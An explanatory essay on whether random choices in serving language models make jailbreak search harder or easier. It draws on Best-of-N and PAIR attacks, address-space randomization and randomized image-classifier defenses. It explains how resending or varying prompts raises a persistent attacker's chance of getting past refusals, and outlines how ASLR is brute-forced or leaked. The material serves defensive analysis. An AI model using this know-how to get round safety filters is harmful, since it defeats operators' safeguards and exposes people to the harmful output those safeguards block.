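# Does randomness in model serving make adversarial search harder or easier?

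## Where randomness enters a served model and what attackers search for

A large language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. A chatbot uses these probabilities to build its answer one piece at a time. Most people use such a model by sending requests to an operator, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, whose serving system passes each request to a copy of the model and returns the answer. Operators train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters around them, but one wording of a forbidden request may still get an answer where another gets a refusal. Adversarial search is the attempt to find an input, called a jailbreak, that defeats these safeguards.

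Serving systems are partly random, so the same request can get different answers when sent twice, and an operator can add more randomness on purpose. Address randomization, an established defense in computer security, puts a program's memory at unpredictable places so that an attacker has to guess them. It is less clear that randomness protects a language model, because it also gives an attacker a new chance with each request.

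### The path of a request

A request contains the user's text and the name of a model. The serving system puts a system prompt before the text, with standing instructions from the operator or from a company that builds on the operator's model. Most services use one fixed system prompt, but Chen, Guo and Yan (2024), in *FlexLLM*, proposed picking one at random on every run from a pool of prompts, some of them reworded by ChatGPT.

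The operator then decides which model the requested name refers to. OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, lists `gpt-5.6` as an alias that routes requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`. A new version may at first reach only some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an account of faults in its service in 2025, mentions small "canary" groups that receive a change before everyone else. An operator could also choose randomly among several model variants for each request. Other switches are triggered by the content of the request rather than by chance. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that safety classifiers (separate programs that screen for forbidden content) can decline a request, which the developer can then send to another Claude model. The attacker may then end up testing two models' safeguards instead of one.

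The operator can add noise to the user's text before the model reads it, for instance by changing some characters. Chen and colleagues mention defenses that do this to several copies of the input, collect an answer to each and take a vote.

Token sampling, the random choice of each next piece of text, comes after that. The last source is unwanted: small rounding differences between machines and between runs can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, even if the operator has turned sampling off.

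### Token sampling and temperature

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, z, and the serving system turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, in which T is the temperature:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model is about to answer a harmful request and has only three possible first tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

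| First token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| "That" | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| "Sure" | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

Halving the temperature doubles every gap between scores. This makes "Sorry" about 55 times as likely as "Sure", up from about 7 times. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so serving systems instead always pick the token with the highest score, here "Sorry".

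A lower temperature makes the model more consistent in whatever it already tends to do, whether or not that is safe. If "Sure" had the highest score in the table, the same change in temperature would raise its probability from 66.5% to 86.7%.

Many systems cut off unlikely tokens before they draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. This p is unrelated to the success probability that p stands for later. With a threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "Sorry" and "That" already add up to 91% in the example, so "Sure" is cut. Anthropic gives 0.99 or 0.999 as its typical threshold, which would keep "Sure". The difference is large for a persistent attacker, because a cut-off can make a token impossible at that point in the answer, while a temperature above 0 only makes it rare. A real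 answer consists of many draws, each of which depends on the tokens before it, so the chance of a harmful answer is not the chance of any single token.

Who controls these settings varies. Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, uses a temperature of 0.8 unless the user changes it. Some hosted models don't let users change the settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer quotes an error message indicating that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. An attacker on such a service can't increase the randomness or switch it off. An attacker who has downloaded the weights controls every random choice, so randomness provides no defense.

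### How long a draw lasts

Call each random choice by the serving system a draw, and its replacement by a new one a redraw. Token sampling redraws constantly, so every request gets a fresh answer. The other choices can last longer, and what separates the possible schedules is what an attacker has to do to get a new draw:

- With a redraw per request, sending the input again is enough.
- With a redraw per conversation, the attacker has to open a new conversation.
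- With a redraw per account, the attacker needs another account.
- With a redraw per deployment, all users face the same draw, and the attacker can only wait until the operator changes it.

Random draws that persist across requests can also arise by accident. In August 2025, a fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had handled a request, follow-ups were likely to go there too. As a result, some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

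A service can make different choices on different schedules. It might assign a model variant to each account and a system prompt to each conversation, but sample tokens anew for every request. Readers therefore learn little from the word "randomized" unless they also know which choices are random and how long each one stays fixed.

### Four kinds of attacker

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write a served system as a function L(P; φ), where P is the prompt and φ is the configuration, which includes the system prompt, temperature and decoding method. An attacker usually changes P, and also φ where the service allows it. In a randomized system, the operator also changes φ at random, and the attacker normally does not see which configuration was chosen. How much this affects the attack depends on how the attacker searches.

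The simplest attacker resends the same input and hopes for a different answer, relying only on the system's own randomness for variety. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this by sending Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model, each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without changing the wording.

A blind-variation attacker randomly changes the input before each try and ignores earlier answers, except to stop once one succeeds. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard example, the Best-of-N attack. The attack program scrambles characters, changes capitalization and adds typing noise while keeping the request readable. It stops when it gets a harmful answer or has made N tries, with N as high as 10,000 for text. These random changes are the attacker's augmentations, which are separate from any noise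 the operator adds.

Other attackers learn from each answer. In PAIR, one of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues ran, one language model rewrites the prompt, the target answers, another model scores the answer, and the score guides the next rewrite. The attacker therefore has to tell whether the last change helped. Randomness in the answers makes that harder to judge, a problem that an attacker who only resends the same prompt does not have.

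Finally, a transfer attacker prepares the attack on another model, usually one with open weights, and then reuses it on the target. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish these attacks from direct ones, which the attacker constructs on the target itself. In *FlexLLM*, Chen and colleagues assume a transfer attacker who has no access to the target and works on a substitute. A test against that attacker is poor evidence about one who can query the target thousands of times.

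These types overlap in practice. Hughes and colleagues also combined blind variation with a prefix they had optimized beforehand. Any of the four can also be an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defense works and designs the attack for it. For example, an attacker who knows that the system prompt changes with each conversation will open many conversations.

### Success rates and success probabilities

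The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR): the share of harmful test requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer within a stated number of tries. For n requests and up to K tries each,

ASR(K) = (number of requests with at least one harmful answer in K tries) ÷ n

The name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, because the rate counts the goals an attacker achieves, not the attacks that succeed. Suppose an attacker tries each of 50 requests 10 times and gets exactly one harmful answer for 20 of the requests. The ASR is 40%, although only 20 of the 500 answers, or 4%, were harmful. An ASR reported without K, the number of tries per request, is therefore close to meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which one attack had 392 answers per request to choose from and the other had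 only one. The rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides which answers are harmful. A judge that is sometimes wrong has more chances to report a false success as K grows.

The per-try success probability, p, is the chance that a single submission of a given input succeeds. It cannot be observed directly. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) reports a similar measure, the "compliance rate", which is the share of 20 answers to the same prompt in which the model fully complied. The 20 answers come from five random seeds (starting values for the sampling) at each of four temperatures, so the rate is an average over temperatures and not the p of any single setting. Twenty tries are also too few to rule out a small p. Even if all 20 were independent draws at one setting and none succeeded, p could still be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. An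 attacker with a budget of thousands of tries can succeed with a much smaller p.

The meaning of p also depends on when the system redraws its random choices. For example, an operator might choose between two system prompts, A and B, with equal probability, and some input might succeed in 10% of tries under A and never under B. If the system redraws the prompt for each request, p is 5% on every try. If it draws once per account, p is 10% for half of all accounts and zero for the other half. The average is 5% in both cases, but with per-account draws, an attacker with a single account has a 50% chance of never succeeding with this input, however often they try.

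### What a try costs

Researchers mostly count tries because tries are easy to count, but Nguyen and colleagues stress that equal numbers of answers do not mean equal amounts of computation. One attack in their benchmark, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, gets a single final answer per request from the target, but first runs 250 optimization steps, each with a batch of 512 candidates. This counts as one try, although it can involve up to 128,000 candidate inputs.

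Attacks can also be measured by how much money they cost. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues put the cost of running their attack on GPT-4o with N = 100 at $9. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so an attempt with 250 tokens in and 500 out costs about 2 cents, and 10,000 such attempts cost $220. The operator can influence this cost by charging for refusals. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company charges for certain refusals even when the block comes before any output, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". This applies to blocks by the classifiers for biology, distillation (training one model on another's answers) and frontier model development. Requests blocked before any output in other categories are free. Anthropic bills its Fable models in the same way.

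Time limits some attackers more than others. An attacker who resends a prompt or varies it without using earlier answers can send many tries at once, up to the operator's rate limit, but one who learns from each answer has to wait for it before writing the next prompt.

Attackers also risk detection, which is the hardest of these burdens to quantify. Each try on a hosted model gives the operator a chance to notice the attack, and a suspended account may cost the attacker more than all the tokens did. Thousands of near-identical requests are conspicuous, but a transfer attacker does most of the work where the operator can't see it and may need only a few tries on the target. Two attacks with the same ASR can therefore differ widely in expense and risk, and a defense that leaves the number of tries unchanged may still make each one more expensive or riskier.

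The question is for which attackers and redraw schedules randomness makes a first success harder, measured in expected tries, money, time and risk of detection. These expectations are averages over the system's draws and the attacker's own random choices. The comparison must be with the same system when the random choice is held fixed, preferably at the safest value available, because otherwise randomness could be credited with a benefit that comes from something else. For instance, *FlexLLM* both searches for safer decoding settings and switches among them at random. If attacks on such a system fail more often, the safer settings may be the whole reason, in which case an operator could get the same benefit by always using the best one.

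## Address randomization and moving-target defense in computer security

Address space layout randomization (ASLR) is the most widely used defense that relies on unpredictability. The PaX project first built it for Linux in 2000, and Windows, macOS, Android and iOS later adopted it. Researchers have since measured how many guesses an attacker needs to defeat it and worked out when replacing the random values with new ones helps.

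### How an unpredictable address stops an exploit

A running program keeps its code and data in memory at numbered addresses. Some programming errors allow a buffer overflow, in which the program copies more data into a memory area than fits and overwrites whatever comes next. An attacker who controls the data can overwrite a return address, the stored number that determines where the processor continues after the current function. The processor then jumps to an address the attacker chose.

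Most systems block instructions from running in memory meant for data, so the attacker usually makes the program jump to code it has already loaded. A common target is libc, the C standard library, which includes a function that runs any command it receives. The attacker needs that function's exact address. Without randomization, the address is the same on every machine with the same software, so the attacker can look it up on a copy. With ASLR, the operating system shifts the library by a random offset, so the address from the attacker's copy is wrong.

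A wrong address usually crashes the program. *Oreo* (2024), a proposal for protecting ASLR against hardware leaks, explains that the operating system places code somewhere in a region much larger than the code itself so that there are enough possible positions. Most addresses in the region therefore have no memory assigned to them, and the operating system ends the program when it tries to use one.

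### Sixteen bits in 216 seconds

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested how long this protection lasts. They attacked the Apache web server on a 32-bit Linux machine with PaX. Apache had no known buffer overflow at the time, so they added one modeled on a real flaw in an Oracle module. PaX placed libc at one of 65,536 possible locations (16 bits of entropy).

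The attack program guessed the address of a libc function that makes a process pause. A wrong guess crashed the process and closed the connection at once, while a right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. Because the library moves as one block, the program could then calculate the addresses of libc's other functions, including the one that runs commands. In ten trials, the break-in took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810.

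The attack could continue after each crash because Apache handles connections in child processes. When one crashed, the parent process started another with the same memory layout, so the attacker could rule out each wrong value and try the next.

One might expect a new layout after every crash to make the attack far harder. With N bits of entropy and a fixed layout, the right value is equally likely to be in any position on the attacker's list of 2^N values. The expected number of tries is

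(1 + 2 + … + 2^N) ÷ 2^N = (2^N + 1) ÷ 2

which for 16 bits is about 32,768. With a redraw after every guess, each try succeeds with probability 1 ÷ 2^N whatever happened before, and the expected number of tries is 2^N, or 65,536. More than one redraw per guess changes nothing. Redrawing can therefore at most double the work of an attacker who only guesses, which Shacham and colleagues describe as "at most 1 bit of security".

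Redrawing the layout after every guess removes the attacker's certainty of success. An attacker always finds a fixed layout within 65,536 guesses, while a system that redraws has a 37% chance of surviving that many. However, the attacker no longer has to keep a list of past guesses and can simply repeat the same one.

### Five kinds of attack

A defense that keeps changing properties of a system in this way is a moving-target defense. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) proposed a general model in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*. The defender uses a random key, such as the memory offset, to transform a service. Honest inputs get essentially the same results as in the original service, but an attack written for the original does no harm. An attacker who knows the key can adapt the attack to it. Evans and colleagues distinguish five kinds of attack, which differ in how much the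 defender gains by changing the key from time to time.

Redrawing the key does not help against a circumvention attack, because the attack does not depend on the key. For example, a website that builds its database queries carelessly has the same flaw under every memory layout. Incomplete randomization also allows such attacks. The Snow Leopard version of Mac OS X moved its libraries but left the program's own code in place, where attackers could use it.

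In a deputy attack, the attacker gets the program to apply the key. The running process must contain the key, because the program needs it to find its own code. A related attack changes only the last byte of an address already in memory. The random part of the address stays correct, so the processor jumps to a nearby function that the attacker has chosen. Redrawing the key doesn't help here either, because the program applies the new key just as it did the old one.

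Shacham and colleagues used brute force. Evans and colleagues group it with entropy reduction, where the attacker designs one guess to work for many keys. For example, the attacker can put a long run of do-nothing instructions before the attack code, so that a jump to any of them reaches that code. A run of 127 such one-byte instructions lets the attacker hit any of up to 128 addresses, which removes up to 7 bits of entropy. Against this class of attacks, redrawing the key at most doubles the expected time.

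A probing attack uses requests that reveal the key, for example by making the server return a piece of memory that contains an address. To stop the attack, the defender has to redraw the key after the leak and before the exploit arrives. Since attackers can build the exploit automatically, the gap may be as short as two network round trips. Evans and colleagues conclude that redrawing the key very frequently could work but is impractical for most services.

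Incremental attacks need many successful probes, each of which reveals part of the key. Redrawing the key can help a great deal against these attacks because it destroys the attacker's progress.

### A key that falls byte by byte

Evans and colleagues illustrate this with instruction set randomization, a defense that scrambles a program's instructions with a secret key. Code that an attacker injects turns into nonsense unless the attacker has scrambled it with the same key. A four-byte key has about 4.3 billion possible values, but an attacker who can test each byte separately needs at most 256 probes per byte, and 128.5 on average, so finding a fixed key takes about 514 probes on average.

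Now suppose the defender changes the key after every m probes and the attacker starts over each time. If the attacker tries the values of each byte in a fixed order, the key determines at which probes the four bytes fall. The attack succeeds if all four of these probes come within the run. For m up to 256, each choice of four probes out of m corresponds to exactly one key, so the chance of success per run is

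P(m) = C(m, 4) ÷ 256^4, where C(m, 4) = m(m − 1)(m − 2)(m − 3) ÷ 24

The denominator in the chapter's general formula is misprinted. It should be s^b, the number of possible keys when a key has b parts with s possible values each. With the printed denominator, the probabilities do not add up to 1.

The expected number of probes is roughly m ÷ P(m). Dividing this by the number of probes per second gives the expected time. *The Illusion of Randomness* (2024), a study of ASLR on desktop systems, uses 300 per second as a realistic rate.

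| Redraw | Chance of success per run | Expected probes | Time at 300 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | certain within 1,024 probes | 514 | 2 seconds |
| Every 256 probes | 1 in 25 | 6,200 | 21 seconds |
| Every 100 probes | 1 in 1,095 | 110,000 | 6 minutes |
| Every 25 probes | 1 in 340,000 | 8.5 million | 8 hours |
| Every 4 probes | 1 in 4.3 billion | 17 billion | 1.8 years |

Evans and colleagues call a redraw every 50 or 100 probes ineffective because the attacker's chance of success soon passes 90%. That is fair in absolute terms, since passing 90% takes about 14 minutes at this rate with m = 100. Yet even this slow schedule multiplies the attacker's work by more than 200, because an attacker who has found three of four bytes loses nearly all of that progress at a redraw. It would at most double the work of an attacker who only guesses, since that attacker has little progress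 to lose.

Redrawing can also add fairly little overhead. Evans and colleagues report that changing such keys every 100 milliseconds slowed programs by 14% on average. A system can instead redraw when something suspicious happens. *On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of RISE, a version of instruction set randomization that changes its key after every crash. A wrong guess causes a crash and therefore a new key, so the attacker would have to guess every byte correctly in a row. But an attacker may find a probe that does not trigger the redraw.

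### Running all variants, or only one

Evans and colleagues also describe N-variant systems, in which the defender runs several differently randomized copies of a server at once, sends every input to all of them and compares how they behave. With two copies, for example, all valid addresses might begin with 0 in one and with 1 in the other. A full address in an exploit can then be valid in only one copy, so the copies behave differently and the system can raise an alarm.

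When a defender runs several copies of a program with different memory layouts and compares their behavior, an attacker gains nothing by learning the layouts. The defense therefore needs no secret key, and guessing, probing and incremental attacks all fail. Circumvention and deputy attacks can still compromise every copy at once. The defender also has to process each request more than once and remove all other randomness, because any harmless difference between the copies would look like an attack.

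Using one variant at a time is cheaper but much weaker, since the attacker then only has to defeat the variant in use. It can even be worse than not rotating. Anderson and Mitchell, in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, two researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, modeled a defender who rotates a machine among several configurations, such as different operating systems. The intruder wants to stay on the machine for some time and has to break in again after each change. Their model gives the intruder's chance of success, a, as

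a = (1 − (1 − e)^o) × (1 − p)^i, with i = (c ÷ h) × (o ÷ 2)

Here o is the number of configurations, e is the chance that the intruder has an exploit for any given one, and p is the chance that the defender detects a break-in. The number of break-ins the intruder needs, i, depends on the length of the operation, c, and the time between changes, h. Adding configurations raises the first factor because at least one is more likely to be vulnerable, but it lowers the second because the intruder needs more break-ins, each of which could be detected.

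With e = 10%, p = 1%, a 24-hour operation and a change every hour, the intruder succeeds 8.9% of the time when there is one configuration. The success rate peaks at 22.7% with six configurations and falls below 8.9% only with 19 or more.

The model is crude. It assumes hourly resets even for the single configuration, although an intruder would need to break into an unchanging machine only once. Correcting this raises the starting figure only to 9.9%. The assumption that exploits for different configurations are independent matters more, because if the same flaw affects all of them, adding configurations does not give the intruder new openings. Still, it makes sense that a few extra variants can add weaknesses faster than obstacles, especially if the defender rarely notices break-ins, whether they fail or succeed.

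### Address randomization on current systems

Some systems still lack ASLR. OSv, a small operating system for running a single application in the cloud, used to give all its instances nearly identical memory layouts. Wollman and Hastings (2026) added ASLR to it in *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*.

Where ASLR is in use, 64-bit processors have made guessing harder, but less so than Shacham and colleagues expected. They thought that such machines would have at least 40 bits available for randomization, which would rule out brute force over a network. The entropy measurements in *The Illusion of Randomness* are well below that:

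| System | Libraries | Main program | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 5.17 | 28.8 bits | 28.9 bits | each program start |
| Linux 6.4 | 19.0 bits if over 2 MB, otherwise 28.9 | 28.8 bits | each program start |
| Windows 11 | 19.0 bits | 17.0 bits | each reboot |
| macOS 13.4 on an M1 chip | 15.6 bits | 11.6 bits | libraries at reboot, program at each start |

The drop on Linux was a side effect of a change that sped up memory management. Since version 5.18, the system handles memory in larger blocks, so a large library has fewer possible starting addresses. Libc, which attackers often target, is large enough to be affected.

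The same researchers tested the 19-bit figure with 500 attacks on a known flaw in sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. Each attack took an average of 555,765 tries and 33 minutes. Linux draws a new layout each time sudo starts, so the expected number of tries is 2^19, or 524,288, which is close to the measured average.

Attackers can also reduce the entropy. An exploit for a 2023 flaw called Looney Tunables filled up to 6 MB of memory with copies of the same text, so that one guess in 4,096 hit a copy. At 300 tries per second, that takes about 14 seconds. Leaked addresses help them too. On Linux, the locations of a program's code and its heap (the memory for data it creates while running) each have almost 29 bits of entropy, but the distance between them has only 13. An attacker who learns one heap address therefore needs about 8,000 guesses to find the code instead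 of hundreds of millions.

Sometimes an attacker can find addresses without guessing or using a leak. Google Project Zero's *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025) describes such a case in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has its own form of ASLR. On Android phones, the Linux kernel keeps a second view of all physical memory at a fixed address, and Google's Pixel phones load the kernel into the same physical location at every start. An attacker can therefore calculate where the kernel's data is. The Linux and Pixel teams both told the researcher that this was intended behavior. Google Project Zero still considers kernel randomization important against remote attacks, but unreliable against an attacker who already runs code on the device.

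New leaks also continue to appear. SQ Magazine (2025) reported a way to obtain addresses on Apple devices without corrupting memory or measuring time. Apple fixed the flaw in March 2025, and there was no sign that attackers had used it. Maar's *From KernelSnitch to Practical msg_msg/pipe_buffer Heap KASLR Leaks* describes leaks of heap addresses from the Linux kernel, whose shared data structures can reveal information much as shared hardware does.

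Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, introduced with the iPhone 17 in 2025, puts the secret in a tag attached to each piece of memory rather than in the memory's address. A program can use that memory only if its request carries the same tag, and a mismatch crashes the app. When the system reuses a piece of memory, it assigns a new tag, so an old reference stops working just when an attacker would exploit it. Security researchers have shown that timing can reveal the tags on Google's Pixel phones, and Apple designed its chip to prevent this.

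Apple's team could not rebuild any of the earlier attacks it tested against this protection. In spring 2026, however, the security company Calif built a working exploit for the macOS kernel on an M5 chip with the protection turned on. Calif had help from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model and finished less than a week after the bugs were found. It withheld the details until Apple could fix the flaws, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the exploit obtained the tags or worked without them.

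### What address randomization depends on

Address randomization owes its success to five conditions, of which language models meet only some.

The key has to stay secret for as long as it is useful. Hobson and colleagues call this timeliness, meaning that the system should change after an attacker observes it and before the attacker can act on the observation. ASLR does poorly here because a process normally keeps its layout until it ends, so a leak stays useful until then. Hobson and colleagues consider bad timing the greatest flaw in existing moving-target techniques.

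The exploit must also depend on the key. If only half of a program's code is randomized, attackers will turn to the other half. On Windows, for example, many attacks targeted some widely used libraries that stayed at fixed addresses because their developers had not turned on randomization. For this reason, Hobson and colleagues treat coverage as all or nothing.

The entropy a defense needs depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. Maleki, Valizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense Games*, express this as a "security capacity", c. For any s and t that add up to c, the attacker's chance of winning within 2^t steps is at most 2^−s. With a capacity of 16, an attacker who can take 1,024 steps has at most a 1 in 64 chance. Combining several defenses adds their entropies if the attacker must guess all the keys at once, but adds only the numbers of guesses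 needed if the attacker can test each key separately.

Address randomization works only if a failed guess sets the attacker back, and that depends on how the operator can practically respond to the crash it causes. The PaX developers suggested a program that watches for crashes and reacts, but Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would work. If the program shuts the server down, anyone can take the service offline by causing crashes. If it reacts only when there are at least ten crashes a minute, an attacker can make nine guesses a minute and still expect to find a 16-bit key in about two and a half days. If it blocks the sender, the attacker can spread the guesses over thousands of hijacked computers.

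Finally, honest users should notice no difference. *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection*, another Sandia paper, puts the overhead of ASLR for users at under 1%, mostly from extra work when a program starts. Ordinary programs work the same wherever their code is in memory, but many exploits need a specific address. Few other moving-target defenses are widely used, and the paper suggests this is because they hindered users and administrators as well as attackers.

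## Why a fresh random draw per request helps a persistent attacker

Redrawing the key at most doubles the work of an attacker who guesses memory addresses, because that attacker can try a different address each time anyway. By contrast, redrawing helps an attacker who resends one input to a language model, because an input that failed once may succeed on a later try. If nothing in the system changed, the model would give the same answer every time, and resending the input would be useless.

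### One chance or many

Suppose one try with a given input succeeds with probability p, and the system makes new, independent random choices for each request. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and N tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Therefore

P(at least one success in N tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the first success takes 1 ÷ p tries on average.

Suppose instead that the operator makes the same random choice once and keeps it. Before the choice, the input has the same chance p of succeeding. Afterwards it either always succeeds or always fails, so the attacker's overall chance is still p, whatever N is.

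If every request has a 1% chance of succeeding on a random draw, about 1 request in 100 succeeds against a frozen system, however often the attacker resends each one. With a fresh draw for each try, 63% of requests succeed within 100 tries and 95% within 299. The figure for the frozen system is an average over possible draws, so the actual share could be much higher or lower if the operator freezes something that affects all requests at once, such as a system prompt.

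Nguyen and colleagues give the practical warning for language models: one refusal does not rule out a harmful answer to the same wording later.

### Differences between requests

An average success rate of 1% could mean that one request in 100 always succeeds and the other 99 never do. Randomness then makes no difference, and the ASR is still 1% after a thousand tries. In general, the ASR after N tries is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N over all requests, where pᵢ is the chance that request i succeeds on a single try. For a given average pᵢ, repetition helps the attacker most when all requests have the same chance.

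| How the 1% average arises | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request at 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Many different values, most of them low | 1% | 8.7% | 40% | 73% |
| 10 requests in 100 at 10%, the rest at 0 | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 request in 100 at 100%, the rest at 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The second row uses a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe a probability that varies from case to case. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use it to predict the results of large attacks from small tests. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape, and its average is α ÷ (α + β). The share of requests with no success after N tries is the product of

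(β + j) ÷ (α + β + j), for j = 0 to N − 1

The row assumes α = 0.4 and β = 39.6. A request that has already failed j times succeeds on the next try with probability α ÷ (α + β + j). This probability falls from 1% on the first try to 0.29% after 100 failures, because the requests that remain are mostly hard ones.

Real requests do differ in this way. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from Best-of-N attacks on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every try fails shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. On most models, the average of this chance over all requests shrank much more slowly, because a few requests had an extremely low chance of success on each try.

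A low failure rate per try can therefore be misleading. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked two defenses with 100 requests, trying each request 100 times. In the first defense, the model judges the request and answers it in a single response, so each try redraws the safety decision along with the answer. It stopped 99.8% of tries, while the second defense, a separate classifier, stopped only 95.6%. Yet the first defense's failures were spread over more requests, so the attack succeeded at least once on 12 requests against it and on 10 against the classifier.

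### The Nag Factor

The best-known argument against randomized defenses comes from work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed so slightly that people still recognize it but the classifier mislabels it. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. This attacker sees only the label, needs a single mistake, and can keep trying with little effort and no risk. The paper calls a randomized defense's weakness against such an attacker the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it.

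Their argument is the formula above from the defender's side. If each try has a chance p of producing a mistake, a randomized classifier labels the image correctly N times in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. A classifier with frozen randomness is correct with probability 1 − p, averaged over the possible draws, and further tries don't change that. Since (1 − p)^N is never larger than 1 − p, the randomized classifier never does better, and it does worse when N > 1 and 0 < p < 1.

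Lucas and colleagues state this as a guarantee for each image, which is too strong. Suppose 10% of the possible noise patterns lead to a mistake on some image, and the operator freezes one of them. The frozen classifier then gets the image wrong every time, while the randomized one has a 35% chance of classifying it correctly ten times in a row. The inequality holds on average over images and draws, which is enough for an operator who cares about the overall rate, but not for one protecting a few critical inputs.

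The formula also depends on whether the attacker has to succeed once or every time. Most attackers need only one harmful answer, so randomness helps them. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a jailbreak as successful only if all k tries work, which makes the expected ASR equal to the average of p^k. By that measure, randomness hurts the attacker.

To test their argument, Lucas and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which classifies several copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. They then split the results into groups of n and counted the most common label in each group as one prediction, which gave them each image's chance of being misclassified. For the frozen version, they used the same n noise patterns for every prediction.

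The frozen version's accuracy stayed constant as the number of tries rose, while the randomized version's fell. This happened for every group size tested, including the 100 copies used in the original smoothing work, although larger groups made the predictions less variable. The images were ordinary test pictures, so the attacker was exploiting mistakes the classifier already made at random.

*DiffHammer*, by Wang, Fu and colleagues, later measured the same effect on DiffPure, a defense that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating diffusion model. On unaltered images, the classifier was right in 91% of single tries, but it was right all ten times for only 77% of images. On adversarial images, it was right in 43% of single tries and all ten times for 23% of images. Differences between images again limited the damage. If every image of each kind had the same chance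 of a mistake, only 39% of the unaltered images and almost none of the adversarial ones would have been classified correctly all ten times. For 46% of the adversarial images, the attack worked on some tries and failed on others. A single test per image cannot reveal this, and *DiffHammer* proves that an unbiased estimate of the risk from M tries requires at least M tests per image.

An operator can also combine several random runs into one answer, so that each run isn't a separate chance for the attacker. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attacked DiffPure in *DiffBreak*, using more accurate calculations than earlier studies. When one mistake in ten runs counted as a success for the attacker, 17% of images survived, compared with 39% when the majority of the ten runs decided. They also write that any randomized defense fails given enough queries, but this is true only for inputs where p is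 above zero.

### Three defenses without their randomness

Lucas and colleagues also claim that removing the randomness from a defense does not make it less robust. They attacked three defenses, each in its original version and in a version that used the same noise every time. Here the attacker uses knowledge of the model's internals to construct an adversarial image, instead of just resending one. The main method was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, within a set limit.

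For randomized smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once the vote included at least five copies. This is somewhat surprising, since knowing the noise patterns should make the defense easier to beat. The second defense adds noise to an image and then moves it toward images that are more likely under its model. Its two versions performed almost identically at four limits on the size of the attacker's change to the image, with one, two or five copies running in parallel.

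DiffPure gave a different result. Lucas and colleagues tested it with fresh noise and with a few fixed noise patterns that it used in turn. Robust accuracy is the share of images the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

| Noise in DiffPure | Robust accuracy | Share of images lost |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed pattern | 67% | 33% |
| Two patterns in turn | 83% | 17% |
| Three patterns in turn | 88% | 12% |
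| Fresh noise each time | 88% | 12% |

Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from removing the noise, not from its randomness. That fits the numbers, since one fixed noise pattern retains about three quarters of the original accuracy. But fixing the noise also nearly triples the share of images lost, which does not fit their broader claim.

The version with three patterns isn't really deterministic either. An attacker who resends an image can get up to three different answers. The attacker could also design an image to defeat all three patterns at once, so the 88% may be too high if the attacker knows about the cycle.

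Whether fresh noise or the fixed pattern protects more images appears to depend on the number of tries. If the remaining 12% risk were the same for every image, fresh noise would protect 68% of images against three tries, slightly more than the fixed pattern, but only 60% against four. If a few images accounted for most of the failures, fresh noise could remain the better defense for many more tries.

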